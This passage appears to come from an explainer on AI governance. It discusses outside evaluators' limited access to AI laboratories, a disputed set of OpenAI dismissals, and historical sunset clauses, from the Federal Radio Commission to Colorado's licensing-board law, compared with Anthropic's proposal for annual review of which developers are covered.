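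Evaluators also depend on companies for information. thezvi says the laboratories have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 over the handling of sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

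Congress tried an expiry date with the Federal Radio Commission, and the 1928 renewal produced the Davis Amendment. An expiry date can therefore let outsiders reopen a settlement that suits an industry, but it can also give the industry another chance to lobby. Colorado passed a law in 1976 to close its licensing boards unless legislators renewed them, and many states copied it, yet few occupational licences have disappeared. Anthropic proposes only that an agency review, at least once a year, which developers the rules cover. Without an expiry date, the rules would continue until Congress voted to repeal them.
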